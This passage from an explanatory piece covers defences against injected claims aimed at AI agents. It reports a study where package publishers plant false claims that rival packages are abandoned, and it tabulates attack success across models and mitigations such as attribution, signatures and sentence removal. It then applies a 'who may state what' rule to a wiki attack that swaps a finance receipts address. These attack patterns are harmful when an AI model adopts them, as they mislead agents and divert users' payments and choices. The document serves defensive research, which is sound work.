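where *W* is the set of effective writers and ∅ means that the two sets have no member in common. On a wiki where all 400 employees can edit everything, no two pages pass. The page and finance's directory don't pass either, strictly, because finance staff can edit both, but an attacker with a salesman's account could change only one of them. This is a weaker condition than the two-party rule for raising trust, which also looks at who administers each source, and it already rules out most of what an assistant would find by searching for a second page.

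### Who is entitled to make the claim?

Another approach is to judge a statement by whether its author had any standing to make it, rather than by whether it is true. Louck and colleagues developed this idea for coding agents that choose software packages from public registries, where publishers describe their own packages.

In one attack, a publisher adds a sentence to its package's description falsely claiming that a competing package has been abandoned. The publisher uses its own account and gives the agent no instructions. In one example, the competitor had a release 14 months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads. The agent still chose the attacker's package because the description called it the "maintained successor".

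Finding out whether a package is really abandoned may require knowing its developers' plans. Finding out whether one publisher owns another's package takes a lookup. A claim is therefore admissible if

*s* = *u* or *s* ∈ AUTHORITY(*p*),

where *s* is the identity of whoever makes the claim, *u* is whom or what it is about, *p* is the kind of claim, and AUTHORITY(*p*) is the set of parties that the platform has named as entitled to make claims of that kind. A publisher may describe its own package. A recognised security team may warn about anyone's, if the registry has put it on the list for such warnings.

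The researchers first tried the simpler option of telling the model who was speaking, by rewriting every description as a quotation from its publisher. In 72 test cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all 72 attacks still succeeded. The model repeated that the publisher had made the claim but then reasoned as if the claim were established, which in access-control logic means that it received "*A* says *s*" and acted on *s*.

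| What the researchers did | Attacks that succeeded | Honest choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed each description to its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warned that nobody had checked the claims | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Marked the suspect sentence as unverified | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Removed the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Removed the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

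Marking the sentence worked almost as well as removing it. In the three failures, the model seems to have mistaken the mark for a warning from the registry about the legitimate package, so the label made the false claim more credible.

Valid digital signatures didn't help either. With a signature attached, 69 of 72 attacks succeeded. In half the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although it proved only who had published the package.

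How much an agent needs this protection depends heavily on its model. Across thirteen more agents, the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, or 51%. Success ranged from none of 24 decisions for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo, with 10 of 24 for Claude Opus 5. Removing the suspect sentence stopped all but 44 of the 426 successful attacks. The sentence didn't cause some of those 44 errors, since 28 wrong choices remained even with the whole description deleted. One model, for example, kept mistaking the older release date for the newer one.

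When everyone was honest, removal still changed 0.9% of choices with one model and 2.6% with another, while deleting whole descriptions changed 12.7% and 21.0%. The researchers read all twelve choices changed by removal and judged four worse, six neutral and two better. Publishers whose text was cut kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions on average. When text was cut only from entries that a separate check for standing had already flagged, removal stopped 130 of 131 attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices.

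The rule has gaps by design. It lets a publisher lie about its own package, and it doesn't cover planted criteria for choosing a package, because those criteria aren't about any particular package. It also suppresses true warnings from anyone who isn't on the list.

### A subject rule for the travel page

Nobody appears to have tested standing on a company wiki, so the following is extrapolation. On a registry, most honest claims are about the publisher's own package, and the platform can identify who wrote each description. Wiki pages are mostly about things that no single editor owns, so a standing check there has to depend mostly on the list of who may state what.

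| Kind of claim | Who may state it | What the assistant does with anyone else's version |
|---|---|---|
| Where to send receipts or payments | Finance | Ignores it and uses finance's latest |
| Mileage rates and hotel limits | Finance | Ignores it and uses finance's latest |
| Whether a page is out of date | The team that owns the page | Mentions the doubt, keeps using the page |
| Whether a hotel has closed | Any employee | Uses it |

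Under a subject rule, the assistant would disregard the receipts address the salesman entered in revision 15, because he isn't in finance, and go back to the one in revision 14. If he had added in the same edit that a hotel in Lisbon had closed, the assistant could use that. The page could stay open to all 400 employees.

A trust tier can't make this distinction because it ranks people, and the rule depends on what they are writing about. Even if the IT department maintains the most carefully reviewed pages in the company, the assistant should ignore a payment address on one of them. Under the same rule, it should ignore an attacker's claim that finance's page is obsolete, since only finance may declare that.

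Some evasions that worked on the models shouldn't work on the rule. The salesman might write that finance had told him about a new address, but he would still be the writer. Louck and colleagues tested their check on this sort of hearsay, and it flagged all 72 cases, although the rewritten claims kept 94% of their power to persuade.

But a strict rule would also block useful corrections. If an employee notices that mail to the finance address bounces, her note may be the first report of the problem. A sensible compromise is to let anyone question an address but let only finance supply a new one. The assistant would tell her colleagues that someone has reported a problem and suggest they ask finance. An attacker could use this to delay expense claims for a few days, but he wouldn't get the receipts.

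The rule does not stop false statements from people who are entitled to make them. It lets through an address that someone in finance copied from a stranger's support ticket, or one typed by an attacker who has taken over her account. It also lets through finance's own outdated rate until finance marks it as expired.

The hardest part in practice would be recognising the claims. Software has to work out that a sentence is about a payment address before it can check who may state one, and people write such sentences in many ways. In the registry study, two models performing this task flagged honest entries at about the same rate, but both flagged only two of the eight entries that at least one of them flagged. For payment addresses, the company can avoid the problem by having the assistant use only finance's directory. The subject rule is then an ordinary edit permission on that directory,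 and no model has to interpret a sentence.
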